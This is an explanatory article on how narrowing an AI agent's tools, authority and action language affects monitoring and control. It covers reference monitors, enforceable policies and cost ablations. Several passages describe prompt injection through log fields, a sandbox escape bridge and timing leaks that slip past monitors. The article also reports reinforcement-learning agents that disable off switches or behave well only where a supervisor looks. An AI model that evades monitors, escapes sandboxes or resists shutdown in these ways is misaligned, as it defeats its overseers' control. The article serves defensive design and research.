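# Narrowing an AI agent's action space to make it easier to monitor and control

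## What an agent's action space is and three ways to narrow it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, proposing an action, receiving the result and choosing what to do next. People use agents to write software, serve customers, prove theorems and run cloud servers. An agent's action space is everything it can do through the software around it, which depends on its tools, the arguments they accept and the access they have. Some engineers give an agent dozens of separate tools, and others give it only a tool for running code. Engineers disagree about which arrangement is easier to oversee, partly because they use "narrow" to mean several things.

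### The loop, the harness and the tools

A language model on its own only produces text. Running the model changes nothing in the world, and an agent can act only through tools, as the Amazon Web Services engineer Marc Brooker points out in *Agent Safety is a Box*. The harness is the ordinary software that runs those tools and returns the results. Anthropic's guide *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the handling of the model's input as parts of the harness.

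*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the conventional software around the model, assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer to the user, which ends the cycle, or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because every action passes through the harness before it takes effect, the harness can block or log it.

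Most agents act through typed tool calls, which invoke named functions with arguments in a fixed format, usually JSON. As Varda and Pai explain in *Code Mode*, the model emits a special marker that has no equivalent in ordinary text, then a JSON message with the function's name and arguments, then a closing marker. The harness pauses the model, reads the message, calls the function and feeds the result back. The format alone guarantees very little about what a call can do. One of Bolin's examples is a weather tool that takes only a latitude and a longitude. Codex's shell tool, in the same list, also takes JSON, but one of its fields holds a command for the computer's command line, which can be nearly anything.

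The tools often come from different suppliers, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to them. An MCP server offers a set of tools with documentation that a model can read. According to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, the company launched MCP in November 2024, and a year later developers were routinely connecting agents to hundreds or thousands of tools.

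A code executor is a single tool that runs whatever program the agent writes. The least structured version is a Unix shell such as bash. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (2026) describes a coding agent that completed tasks at about the same rate after its tools were reduced to bash and a media viewer. Code mode, which Varda and Pai introduced at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, is more structured. Their software converts each MCP tool into a function, and the agent can use the tools only by writing programs that call those functions. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) describes a working system of this kind that puts 38 tools behind one tool named `run_python`.

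Agents' programs usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach. In Varda and Pai's design, the sandbox has no internet connection, and programs can reach outside it only through the permitted functions. The passwords and access keys stay outside with the harness. A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it, and designs differ in what they include. Willison (2026) describes a pattern in which the agent's code runs inside the sandbox while the agent itself stays outside. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from MCP servers have to supply their own protections.

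One reason for this caution is prompt injection, in which someone redirects an agent by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as a web page or a file. The attack is possible because the model receives tool results and the user's request through the same channel. Markers distinguish the two, but the model reads both in the same way, and nothing guarantees that it will treat an instruction inside a file as data.

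### Where an overseer can stand

A monitor is a program or model that evaluates an agent's actions and may block them. It can work at several points in the loop. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a set of controls in which a classifier can block single actions, a second monitor flags suspicious live sessions, and a third reviews old records offline. Separate security controls restrict what leaves the network, regardless of the monitors' results.

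Human approval varies in a similar way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes approval before each consequential action, review after the action but before the agent commits the result, and escalation, where the agent runs freely until a risk signal halts it. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the design of that step to whoever builds the application.

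Code mode changes what an overseer sees at each of these points. In an example from Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns*, a short program fetches a list of active projects, then loops through them and fetches the tasks for each. The harness receives one outer call. The number of inner calls depends on how many projects exist, which the program's text doesn't show. A person who approves the outer call approves a plan, while checking each inner call lets an overseer examine the actual arguments. Cloudflare advises putting permissions and approvals at the inner calls, before anything takes effect, and warns that running code in a sandbox "does not replace authorization".

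### Seeing and stopping

Monitorability is how reliably an overseer can tell, from what it is shown, whether an agent is misbehaving. The research literature defines it slightly more generally. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses Guan and colleagues' wording, "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", and lets the experimenter choose the property. Control is the ability to prevent, stop or undo harmful actions, even when the agent is untrustworthy.

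An agent can become easier to monitor without becoming easier to control. If a company keeps a complete log of everything its agent does and an engineer reads it each morning, the engineer will spot every wrongful deletion, but only after the files are gone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same point about human approval, which doesn't provide meaningful control if the person is shown the wrong evidence or is asked only after the change has been made.

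Control can also improve while monitorability stays the same or gets worse. A reviewer who doesn't understand a program may still know that it cannot send data anywhere, because the sandbox has no network connection. Code mode may even hide information from a monitor. In one of Red Hat's tests, the sandbox handled 5,984 characters of responses from three services and passed 147 characters back to the agent. Red Hat reasonably counts this as a saving, since the model has less to read. But a monitor that reads only the agent's conversation also gets only those 147 characters, unless the harness separately records the data entering and leaving the sandbox.

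*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also distinguishes monitoring from control. Its principles for managing agents include separate entries for auditability and legibility, which concern seeing what an agent does, and for least privilege and interruptibility, which concern limiting and stopping it.

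### Three things that "narrowing" can mean

An engineer can cut the number of entry points, meaning the tools or interfaces through which the agent submits actions. In *Code Mode*, a Cloudflare broadcast, Tomé and Curry discuss an extreme case in which an agent reaches the company's entire programming interface, more than 2,500 operations, through two tools. The agent can still do everything it could have done with 2,500 separate tools. Martin Monperrus goes further with an agent whose initial number of entry points gives no idea of its reach, because it starts with a single tool for creating other tools. When asked to count the functions in a software package, it first builds one tool to find the package, another to list a folder and a third to count lines.

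Or the engineer can reduce the agent's authority, which is what its actions can reach or change: files, networks, accounts, money. Brooker gives the example of a customer-service agent with a refund tool. A policy outside the agent permits a refund only if the amount is below 500. The agent has the same tool with the same arguments as before, and the policy holds whatever the model has read or concluded. (Security engineers call the general principle least privilege: a program should have only the authority its task needs.)

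Another way to narrow the action space is to make the action language less expressive. A call to `delete_file` with one path can express only one deletion, so a reader knows what it will do without running it. A general programming language has variables, loops and conditions, so a program's effect may depend on the state of its environment when it runs. Some tools fall in between, such as a delete tool that accepts wildcards or a database tool that accepts only read-only queries.

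An action space can be narrow by one of these measures and wide by another. A single unrestricted shell is only one entry point, but it has very broad authority and a very expressive language. An agent with forty typed tools that each look up one public statistic has many entry points and almost no power to do harm.

### One task in three designs

Suppose a company's web server keeps its logs in the folder `/var/log/app`. An agent must delete the logs that are more than 30 days old and email the operations team a list of what it deleted. Forty files are old enough to delete.

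With typed tools, the agent might have `list_files`, `delete_file` and `send_email`. It lists the folder, makes forty `delete_file` calls like the one below, and sends the email, for 42 calls in all.

```
{"name": "delete_file",
 "arguments": {"path": "/var/log/app/access.log.37"}}
```

An overseer sees a named action and its exact target, and the harness can enforce a rule such as "delete only inside this folder" with a simple check on the path. But the call does not contain the file's age, so a reviewer has to look it up in the earlier listing. If a person must approve each deletion, they have to approve forty calls.

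With a raw shell, the agent submits one call containing two commands:

```
find /var/log/app -name "access.log.*" -mtime +30 -print -delete > /tmp/deleted.txt
mail -s "Old logs deleted" ops@example.com < /tmp/deleted.txt
```

The command is short enough for an experienced administrator to read at a glance. It states the age limit but not the forty file names, which the computer works out at run time. Small changes also matter a great deal. If `-delete` came before `-name`, the command would try to delete everything in the folder. The same shell would accept a command to upload the logs to a stranger or erase the user's documents, provided the account it runs under has permission.

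In the last design the agent has a code executor whose sandbox contains no files of interest and no network connection, only two permitted functions. An engineer has written `delete_old_logs` so that it works in that one folder, refuses any age below 14 days and returns the names of the files it deleted. The other function, `email_ops`, sends text to the operations team and has no field for an address. The agent submits:

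```
deleted = delete_old_logs(min_age_days=30)
email_ops("Deleted:\n" + "\n".join(deleted))
```

An overseer can read the program before it runs, and the harness can log the two inner calls with their arguments, including the full text of the email. In Red Hat's system, for example, each inner call leaves the sandbox as a JSON message with a tool name and arguments. Even if the agent wrote two hundred lines of incomprehensible code, the worst it could do through these functions is delete logs more than 14 days old and send unwanted emails to the operations team.

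The designs also differ in what a prompt injection can make the agent do. Web servers commonly record the browser name that a visitor's software supplies, and a visitor can put any text there. An agent that opens a log to write a better summary might read an instruction to email the log to an outside address. With a raw shell, the agent could do so with one more command. In the typed design, the agent could do so if it also had a tool for reading files, since `send_email` would accept the outside address. A monitor could see that address in the call. The two-function executor has no function that would let the agent send the email.

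That last protection depends on the sandbox. Red Hat found that in one version of its sandbox, Python code could reach the host machine's files and network through a built-in bridge to JavaScript. Code injected by an attacker could have used that bridge to steal access keys. Red Hat closed the gap, but a program with only two permitted functions may still have other ways to reach outside its sandbox.

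The code executor also isn't responsible for all of the improvement, since an engineer could offer the same two functions as ordinary typed tools, with no programs involved.

| Design | Entry points | Authority | Action language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate typed tools | 3 | Any file the delete tool can reach, any email address | Single calls |
| Raw shell | 1 | Everything the user's account can reach | General programs |
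| Executor with two functions | 1 | Older logs in one folder, one email recipient | General programs |
| The same two functions as typed tools | 2 | Older logs in one folder, one email recipient | Single calls |

The setups in the bottom two rows give the agent the same authority. The executor has one fewer entry point, but the overseer has to deal with general programs. For a task this simple, typed tools look easier to oversee. The case for code gets stronger when a task needs dozens of interdependent steps, because the program puts the logic connecting them in one place.

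### What each side claims

Rijnard van Tonder, who builds agents for formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as intended), advocates a code-only agent, in which running code is the only tool. Developers then have only one boundary to enforce, and others can check the program the agent leaves behind. In *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools*, Ronacher (2025) describes an agent that debugged a crashing program by sending Python code through a single tool, then saved its work as a script. The first session took about 45 seconds and seven tool calls. The script repeated it in under five seconds, and a person could run it without an agent. In *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post, Carey similarly describes the agent's code as "a compact plan".

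Ronacher concedes that a tool which runs arbitrary code may remove some of the remaining safety, but he sees little point in securing the tool if it can run any bash command anyway. A good record of what happened helps with monitoring but doesn't restrict the agent's authority.

Brooker argues that agents are useful because they are flexible problem solvers, and that this flexibility makes it hard to guarantee anything by constraining how they think. He therefore wants to enforce limits with a "box", a deterministic layer outside the agent whose only opening is a gateway. The agent cannot go around the gateway because the environment blocks network traffic to anywhere else. The gateway handles named tools with typed arguments, so it can enforce his refund policy by recognising a refund and reading its amount. Brooker is arguing for a single boundary, with any number of typed tools behind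 it, rather than for a single code tool.

Advocates of typed tools point to the information these tools give the harness. Anthropic's guide to harness design says that a bash tool supplies only a command string, "the same shape for every action", whereas a dedicated tool has named arguments that the harness can intercept, block, display to a user or log. The guide suggests dedicated tools particularly for actions that are hard to reverse. It says that having a second model judge whether each shell command is safe can reduce the need for dedicated tools, but only for tasks where users trust the general direction of the work.

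The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Code mode with a few permitted functions has the single boundary that Brooker wants, and its inner calls have the names and arguments that Anthropic wants. The camps still disagree about what happens before those calls, specifically whether a person or a monitor can judge an agent better from one program or from a long series of small actions. A separate dispute is about which interface makes agents more capable. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) counts three contradictory existing claims on that question.

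## What security theory says about one channel and many

Computer security engineers had a version of this argument in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and many of those people wrote and ran their own programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) saw the main danger as a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to take over the machine. An AI agent that can run code is in a similar position, because it has a legitimate account and writes its own programs, and its owner can't be sure what it will try.

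### The reference monitor

Anderson's panel recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The list amounts to a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permitted operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

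The hardware and software that do the checking must be tamperproof and must run on every attempt. They must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody has reason to believe that the checks always run and work.

Anderson's example of a real failure was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and the hardware suspended the memory check while the operating system worked on their behalf. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checker, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it.

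All three requirements apply to the checker, and none of them limits how many tools the agent can have. An agent with forty typed tools can meet them if every call passes through one small, well-isolated part of the harness, while an agent with a single shell fails them if the shell can edit the harness's own files. A single entry point helps in practice because engineers are less likely to forget to guard it. Codex, for example, sandboxes only its own shell tool, so each MCP server a user adds is another place where a check may be missing.

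Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe two difficulties in applying this idea to agents. Many of the monitors now in use are language models. Even if a model correctly denies 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can keep searching for the other 1%, and nobody can prove that the model will always enforce its policy. It therefore isn't a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, though it may be useful as an alarm.

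A check on tool calls may also sit at the wrong level. An agent that operates a web browser may have only simple tools for clicking and typing, and a rule about screen coordinates can't express "don't buy anything". Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages the browser sends to websites, because those messages show what a click does. A typed tool call is easy to judge only when its name and arguments correspond to something the overseer cares about.

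### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles that security engineers still teach. Three of them come up often in arguments about agents:

- **Economy of mechanism:** keep the design as simple and small as possible. Ordinary use doesn't reveal an unwanted way in, because ordinary users don't try improper paths. People have to find such flaws by inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only for a small design.
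- **Complete mediation:** check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember an earlier check to save time, since the user's authority may have changed in the meantime.
- **Least privilege:** limit authority to what the job requires, which contains the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

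Economy of mechanism is the principle that most favors a single channel, but how much it does depends on which parts of the system an engineer counts. One `run_python` tool looks simpler than the 38 tools Red Hat put behind it, but it requires the overseer to trust the whole sandbox, including its version of Python. Red Hat found a bridge from Python to JavaScript, the sort of flaw Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, because no ordinary task would have exposed it. A function that checks whether a path lies inside one folder is much easier to inspect than a language runtime.

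Complete mediation requires a check on every path, and there can be many paths. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design with several checkpoints. One component decides which personal data a temporary agent receives, a firewall inspects every message between that agent and outside services, and a filter examines the answer on its way back. Complete mediation also counts against approving a program once and then not checking the calls it makes.

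Least privilege doesn't determine how many tools an agent should have. If anything, separate tools make it easier to apply, since an engineer can give each one its own credentials, while a single executor tends to accumulate the permissions of everything behind it. It is harder to know which permissions a task requires. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions ought to change, but by then the agent may have read text that a stranger wrote. A phone app's developer can choose its permissions before anyone installs it, whereas an agent's needs become clear only when the user gives it a task.

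Another of the eight principles, least common mechanism, counts against sharing. Any mechanism that serves all users may leak information between them, and a mistake in it can harm them all. A company that routes every department's agents through one executor has only one component to inspect, but a single failure could expose every department. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and engineers have to trade off these two.

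They also doubted that recording a break-in could substitute for preventing it. A thief who forces open a filing cabinet leaves it broken, but a clever intruder on a computer can undo the damage and erase the log. An agent's log is therefore useful evidence only if the agent can't write to it.

### Why programs are hard to judge in advance

Anderson's panel had also noticed that security depended on what users could express. It thought a secure system for people who only submitted queries was possible with 1972 equipment, provided that trustworthy staff built it and users couldn't turn it into a general programming system. It knew of no way to certify a system on which users wrote their own programs.

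Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, explains part of the difficulty. It concerns questions about what a program does, not how its code is written. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever deletes a file. If a delete command were added to the end of a program that otherwise deletes nothing, a perfect checker would answer "yes" exactly when the original program eventually finishes. The checker could therefore tell which programs finish and which run forever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

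*The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), written for W3C, the body that sets standards for the web, recommends choosing the least powerful computer language suitable for the purpose. It ranks languages from plain descriptions, such as HTML, to general programming languages, such as Java. It notes that people typically can't determine what a program in a general language will do without running it, and that weaker languages are usually easier to secure.

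One of their examples is JSON, which most typed tool calls use. JSON is a subset of JavaScript's notation that can state data but can't compute anything. A typed call and a code-mode program in JavaScript are therefore a weak and a strong member of the same language family. (Calls that carry a shell command, like those to Codex's shell tool, are the exception.)

Code can often be reviewed despite the theorem, which rules out only a checker that works for all programs. A reviewer has to judge just the program at hand, and many are as easy to read as the two-line one in the log-cleaning example. A cautious checker can also reject every program it cannot analyse, though it will then reject some harmless ones. The danger is greatest when an agent is trying to mislead its overseer, since it can deliberately write programs that are hard to analyse. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn also warn that people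 who use too weak a language end up with clumsy workarounds that are hard to follow, and requiring forty separate approvals for forty deletions might be an example.

Typed calls have this problem too. Each call is easy to read, but an overseer can't work out the next one from it, because the logic that chooses the next call is inside a neural network that nobody can read as a program. Code makes some of that logic readable. Christodorescu and colleagues see promise in systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent writes its plan as code and ordinary program analysis can then trace where data would go. They assume that the code calls tools with clear meanings. An analyst could learn much less from a plan made up of calls to `run_shell`.

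So a program is harder to judge than a single call but covers more of the agent's plan. Theory alone doesn't settle which difference matters more for monitoring.

### What a monitor can enforce while a program runs

A monitor that can watch a program and stop it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out what such monitors can enforce. They observe a program's steps as they happen, without information about what it will do later or might have done instead, and halt it when its next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way.

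Let A(r) mean that the monitor finds a run r acceptable. A monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

1. A set of possible runs satisfies the policy exactly when A(r) is true for every run r in the set. The monitor can then judge each run by itself.
2. If A(p) is false for a partial run p, it is also false for every continuation of p. Nothing that happens later can redeem a bad start.
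3. If A(r) is false, it is already false for the first i steps of r, for some finite i. The monitor can then reject the run after a finite time.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. An example is "Never delete a file outside this folder." The policy "Every customer who pays eventually receives the service" is not a safety property, because the service could still arrive however long the customer has waited, so the monitor could never detect a violation.

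Policies about the flow of information also fall outside the class. Suppose an agent sends a routine report at 9:04 if its company has signed a secret contract and at 9:05 if it hasn't. Either report looks innocent by itself, but its timing reveals whether the company signed. A monitor watching one run can't detect this leak because it can't see what the agent would have done otherwise.

A monitor can prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file yet. It allows everything before the first read, and after that it halts the program if it tries to send a message. The rule is easy to enforce, but it also stops many harmless runs. In the log-cleaning task, it would block the email to the operations team if listing the folder counted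 as reading a file.

Even this rule requires a monitor that sees every relevant step, is isolated from the program and can stop it. Being a safety property is necessary for this kind of enforcement but not sufficient. For example, "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it by stopping time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) distinguished actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, and *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) corrected a flaw that had let some unenforceable policies into Schneider's class.

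Narrowing the action space helps most with the requirement that the monitor see every relevant step. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in the system, and the rule works only if the monitor recognises all of them. With a shell and an open network connection, these include email, web requests, file transfers and even lookups of website addresses. The two-function executor leaves only `email_ops`, as long as the code can't escape the sandbox. The monitor can check each call as it leaves the sandbox without understanding the agent's code, so even a general program that is very hard to judge in advance can be easy to confine.

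Schneider also showed that ruling out more of a system's possible runs can never cause a safety property to fail. An agent that satisfies a safety property will therefore still satisfy it after an engineer removes some of the agent's authority. In the extreme case, an agent that can do nothing satisfies every safety property but is useless.

### DADL as a worked case

Dunkel (2026), in *DADL*, describes a format for connecting agents to web services that uses both a weak language and a strong one. An engineer writes a file that lists the service's tools, and a shared runtime reads the file, supplies the passwords and sends the requests. If the logs in the earlier example were behind a web service, part of the file might look like this:

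```
base_url: https://logs.example.com/v1
tools:
  list_logs:
    method: GET
    path: /logs
    access: read
  delete_log:
    method: DELETE
    path: /logs/{name}
    access: dangerous
```

The basic format cannot contain program code. Dunkel calls the resulting property declarative closure, meaning that a file's tools can reach only a finite set of web endpoints, which a reader can determine from the file alone. Here there are two endpoints. A hand-written MCP server generally offers no such guarantee, because its code may construct new addresses while it runs. Because the part of DADL that a reviewer has to check contains no programs, it avoids the difficulty that Rice's theorem describes.

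Dunkel argues that with declarative closure, a reviewer who reads the whole file has seen every endpoint, with no hidden code left to examine. Declarative closure doesn't determine how often an agent will use an endpoint, in what order or with what arguments. A long file can also still be hard to understand, and the one for GitHub has about 2,700 lines and 200 tools.

Closure also doesn't limit what the listed endpoints can do. It holds for a file whose only endpoint returns the weather and for one whose only endpoint runs any command on a remote server. The access labels (`read`, `write`, `admin` and `dangerous`) give some information about effects, but the file's author assigns them and can get them wrong. The request method can't replace the labels because it doesn't reliably show what a request does. In Dunkel's examples, `POST /search` only retrieves data, while `GET /admin/reset-cache`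 is dangerous.

Some jobs need to combine several endpoints, so DADL also allows "composite tools", which are short JavaScript functions that call the file's other tools. These functions can't add endpoints, but their calls may depend on data that arrives while they run. A file with composite tools therefore carries the flag `contains_code: true`, and Dunkel advises reviewers to treat it as code. A sandbox blocks direct access to files and the network and, by default, stops each function after 30 seconds. Dunkel does not prove that the sandbox is secure, and leaves open how to balance auditability and expressiveness.

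Agents use DADL through code mode. They reach a public catalogue of 1,833 tools across 20 services through just two entry points, `search` and `execute`. The main reason for this design is economy, since it cuts the tool descriptions that the model has to read from about 142,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to about 1,000. To delete the old logs, the agent might submit this program to `execute`:

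```
const logs = await api.list_logs();
for (const log of logs.filter(l => l.age_days > 30)) {
  await api.delete_log({ name: log.name });
}
```

As in Cloudflare's example, the program's text doesn't contain the arguments of its inner calls. The names of the logs appear only when the loop runs and each call reaches the runtime. Any software along the way could inspect calls sent over the protocol, but only the runtime can inspect the inner calls.

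Dunkel's runtime uses that position to act as a reference monitor. It checks each inner call against the user's role and the tool's access label before sending the request, then records the outcome. If a composite tool labelled `read` calls a tool labelled `dangerous`, the outer label gives the inner call no extra permission. But companies have to adapt approval screens and logs designed for every operation to be a separate tool.

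Dunkel also notes that a prompt injection can now supply a whole program instead of a single call. Each inner call still goes through the access check. But if the user is allowed to both read customer records and send messages, checking calls one at a time won't stop a program that reads the records and sends them to a stranger. The runtime would also need a rule that takes earlier calls into account, such as Schneider's ban on sending after reading.

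### When agents learn from being stopped

Schneider's analysis treats the program as fixed. But developers train AI agents, and an agent trained under restrictions may adapt to them. Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, offers some theory about how this happens.

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, studied when an overseer can remove actions without removing the best one. Let Q\*(s, a) be the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting perfectly afterwards. The overseer has only an estimate, Q_H(s, a), which is never wrong by more than β. In each situation the overseer keeps the actions that satisfy

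```
Q_H(s, a) ≥ (highest estimate in s) − 2β
```

and blocks the rest. The best action always survives, because its estimate can be at most β too low and a rival's at most β too high. With β = 5 and a highest estimate of 80, the overseer blocks everything below 70. An action with an estimate of 70 might really be worth 65, while the best action might be worth 85, so a surviving action can be up to 4β, or 20 points, worse than the best.

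Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the agent's behaviour as a whole, but their proof covers only one action at a time. An agent that makes a 20-point mistake at every step can lose much more than 20 points in total. Their rule also applies to each situation separately, whereas an engineer who deletes a tool removes it from every situation. Deleting the tool doesn't hurt performance only if the agent can always do as well without it.

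Even when the best action is preserved, agents can differ in how they respond to being blocked. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, to cases where the executed action may differ from the one the agent chose. It finds that common learning algorithms respond very differently to such modifications.

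Q-learning updates its estimate for the action that was actually executed and assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action next. If a supervisor replaces action X with action Y, the agent updates its estimate for Y and leaves its estimate for X unchanged, so it ends up behaving as though the supervisor didn't exist. Virtual Sarsa has the same result, because it assumes that the agent's next choice will be executed. Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action that is actually executed, so the agent learns to avoid situations in which a supervisor would intervene. Evolution strategies try many versions of the agent's whole behaviour and keep those with the highest reward, including any that get past the supervisor.

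Langlois and Everitt tested all four in a small artificial world. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and in either setting it can complete its task honestly or exploit a flaw for one extra point. It earns two more points in reality than in the simulation. Whenever the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks how it would behave in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces it to abort, and the agent loses three points. In a separate test, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch.

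| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task honestly | Exploits | Yes |

The choices in the first test were the same in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned little because the supervisor kept catching them, but their behavior made the flaw obvious. Evolution strategies earned the most by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking.

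Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because they ignored its effect on their actions too.

The agent's observations matter as much as its algorithm. In the design by Abel and colleagues, a blocked agent stays where it is and receives a large penalty for the action it attempted. To the agent, the block then looks like an ordinary fact about the world, and even Q-learning will take it into account. A harness that returns "permission denied" similarly gives a language-model agent information about its limits. Langlois and Everitt didn't test the methods that companies typically use to train language models, so their results don't show whether such agents will take restrictions into account. They do show that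 developers can't assume a restriction will leave an agent's other behaviour unchanged.

### What the experiments should find

If an agent's tools are merged into one entry point without changing its authority, its action language or the checks on inner calls, theory gives no reason to expect less harm or a monitor that catches more of it. A single entry point should help only by closing paths that previously had no check. If merging the tools still helps when every path was already checked, the theory is incomplete.

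Cutting authority should have a larger effect. Harms that depend on the removed access should fall to zero regardless of the model or prompt injection, and researchers should be able to trace any exception to a hole in the boundary. Task success should not fall until the cuts remove something a task needs. A monitor may not become more accurate at judging the remaining actions. Because agents may learn to work around refusals, experiments that restrict privileges should count attempted workarounds as well as completed harms.

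Theory supports two competing predictions about the action language. If the difficulty of analysing programs matters most, monitors should judge single typed calls more accurately than programs with the same authority. The gap should grow when programs contain loops, conditions and outside data, or when an agent writes them to mislead. It should shrink when the monitor also sees the calls the program makes. If seeing the whole plan matters more, monitors should judge programs more accurately, especially on long tasks where each step is harmless but the combination is harmful. A researcher can test this by showing the same monitor the same harmful plan twice, once as a program and once as a series of calls.

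## Ablations: what a single channel costs in success and money

A company is unlikely to narrow its agent's action space if the agent then fails at its job or costs twice as much to run. Researchers estimate these effects with ablations, experiments that remove or swap one component and hold the rest fixed. Most published ablations of agents' tools compare a set of separate tools with a single tool for running code. Researchers count the tasks the agent completes and the tokens the model reads and writes, which vendors bill for. Few of these ablations measure safety, so the results mostly concern how narrowing affects task success and running costs.

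### Three claims about the best interface

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, a design in which the agent acts by writing Python instead of JSON tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as up to 20% higher task success, with 30% fewer turns, on tasks that need several tools.

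Yang and colleagues tested a different swap with SWE-agent, which repairs software. They gave a model either an ordinary shell or a set of commands designed for models, and compared the two on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. They report that the special commands raised the success rate by 10.7 percentage points.

The same project later released mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines whose only tool is bash. Yang and colleagues report that it scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the benchmark. The score shows that a strong model can do well without special commands, but not whether such commands still help, because models had improved a great deal in the meantime.

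Anthropic and Cloudflare made the third claim, that agents should call their tools through code, and reported that this cut token use by 98–99%. All three claims could be true, since each comes from a different combination of model, harness and task.

### One agent with three sets of tools

In July 2026 Yang and colleagues published a comparison that held those things fixed. They used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), and gave each agent three sets of tools:

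- **Full set:** the agent's usual tools for reading, searching and editing files, plus a shell.
- **Bash only:** the shell and the tools for reading and searching, but no editing tools.
- **Code only:** one MCP tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python and Bash in a session that keeps its variables between calls.

Each agent attempted 93 computation tasks, such as data processing and numerical problems, and 100 SWE-bench tasks that required changes to an existing repository. Yang and colleagues ran each agent on each task three times, for a total of about 3,500 runs. For the repository tasks, they erased the project's version history so that the agent couldn't look up the real fix, and they added the grading tests only after the agent had finished.

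The table compares the code-only agent with the cheaper of the two alternatives, which was the bash-only agent for computation tasks and the agent with the full tool set for repository tasks. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Tasks | Agent | Pass rate | Cost | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6%* | −33.6%* | −2.9% |
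| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% | −15.8%* | −2.7% |
| Repository | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% | +26.0% | +39.9%* |
| Repository | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9%* | −24.8%* | −0.7% |

The agents passed about as many tasks with one tool as with many. In each row of the table, the agent either usually passed with all three tool sets or usually failed with all three on at least 91% of tasks.

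Vendors charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and users can't turn this discount off, so a run's cost depends partly on timing. Yang and colleagues adjusted each run's cost to reduce this effect. The two significant savings don't depend on the adjustment, since they were 24.4% and 17.8% without it.

Removing tools doesn't save money by itself. On repository tasks, Codex cost 4.8% more with only bash than with its full set of tools, a significant difference. The bash-only and code-only agents had both lost their editing tools, so Codex's saving in the code-only setup must come from how it used `execute_code`.

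### Why code saved Codex money but not Claude Code

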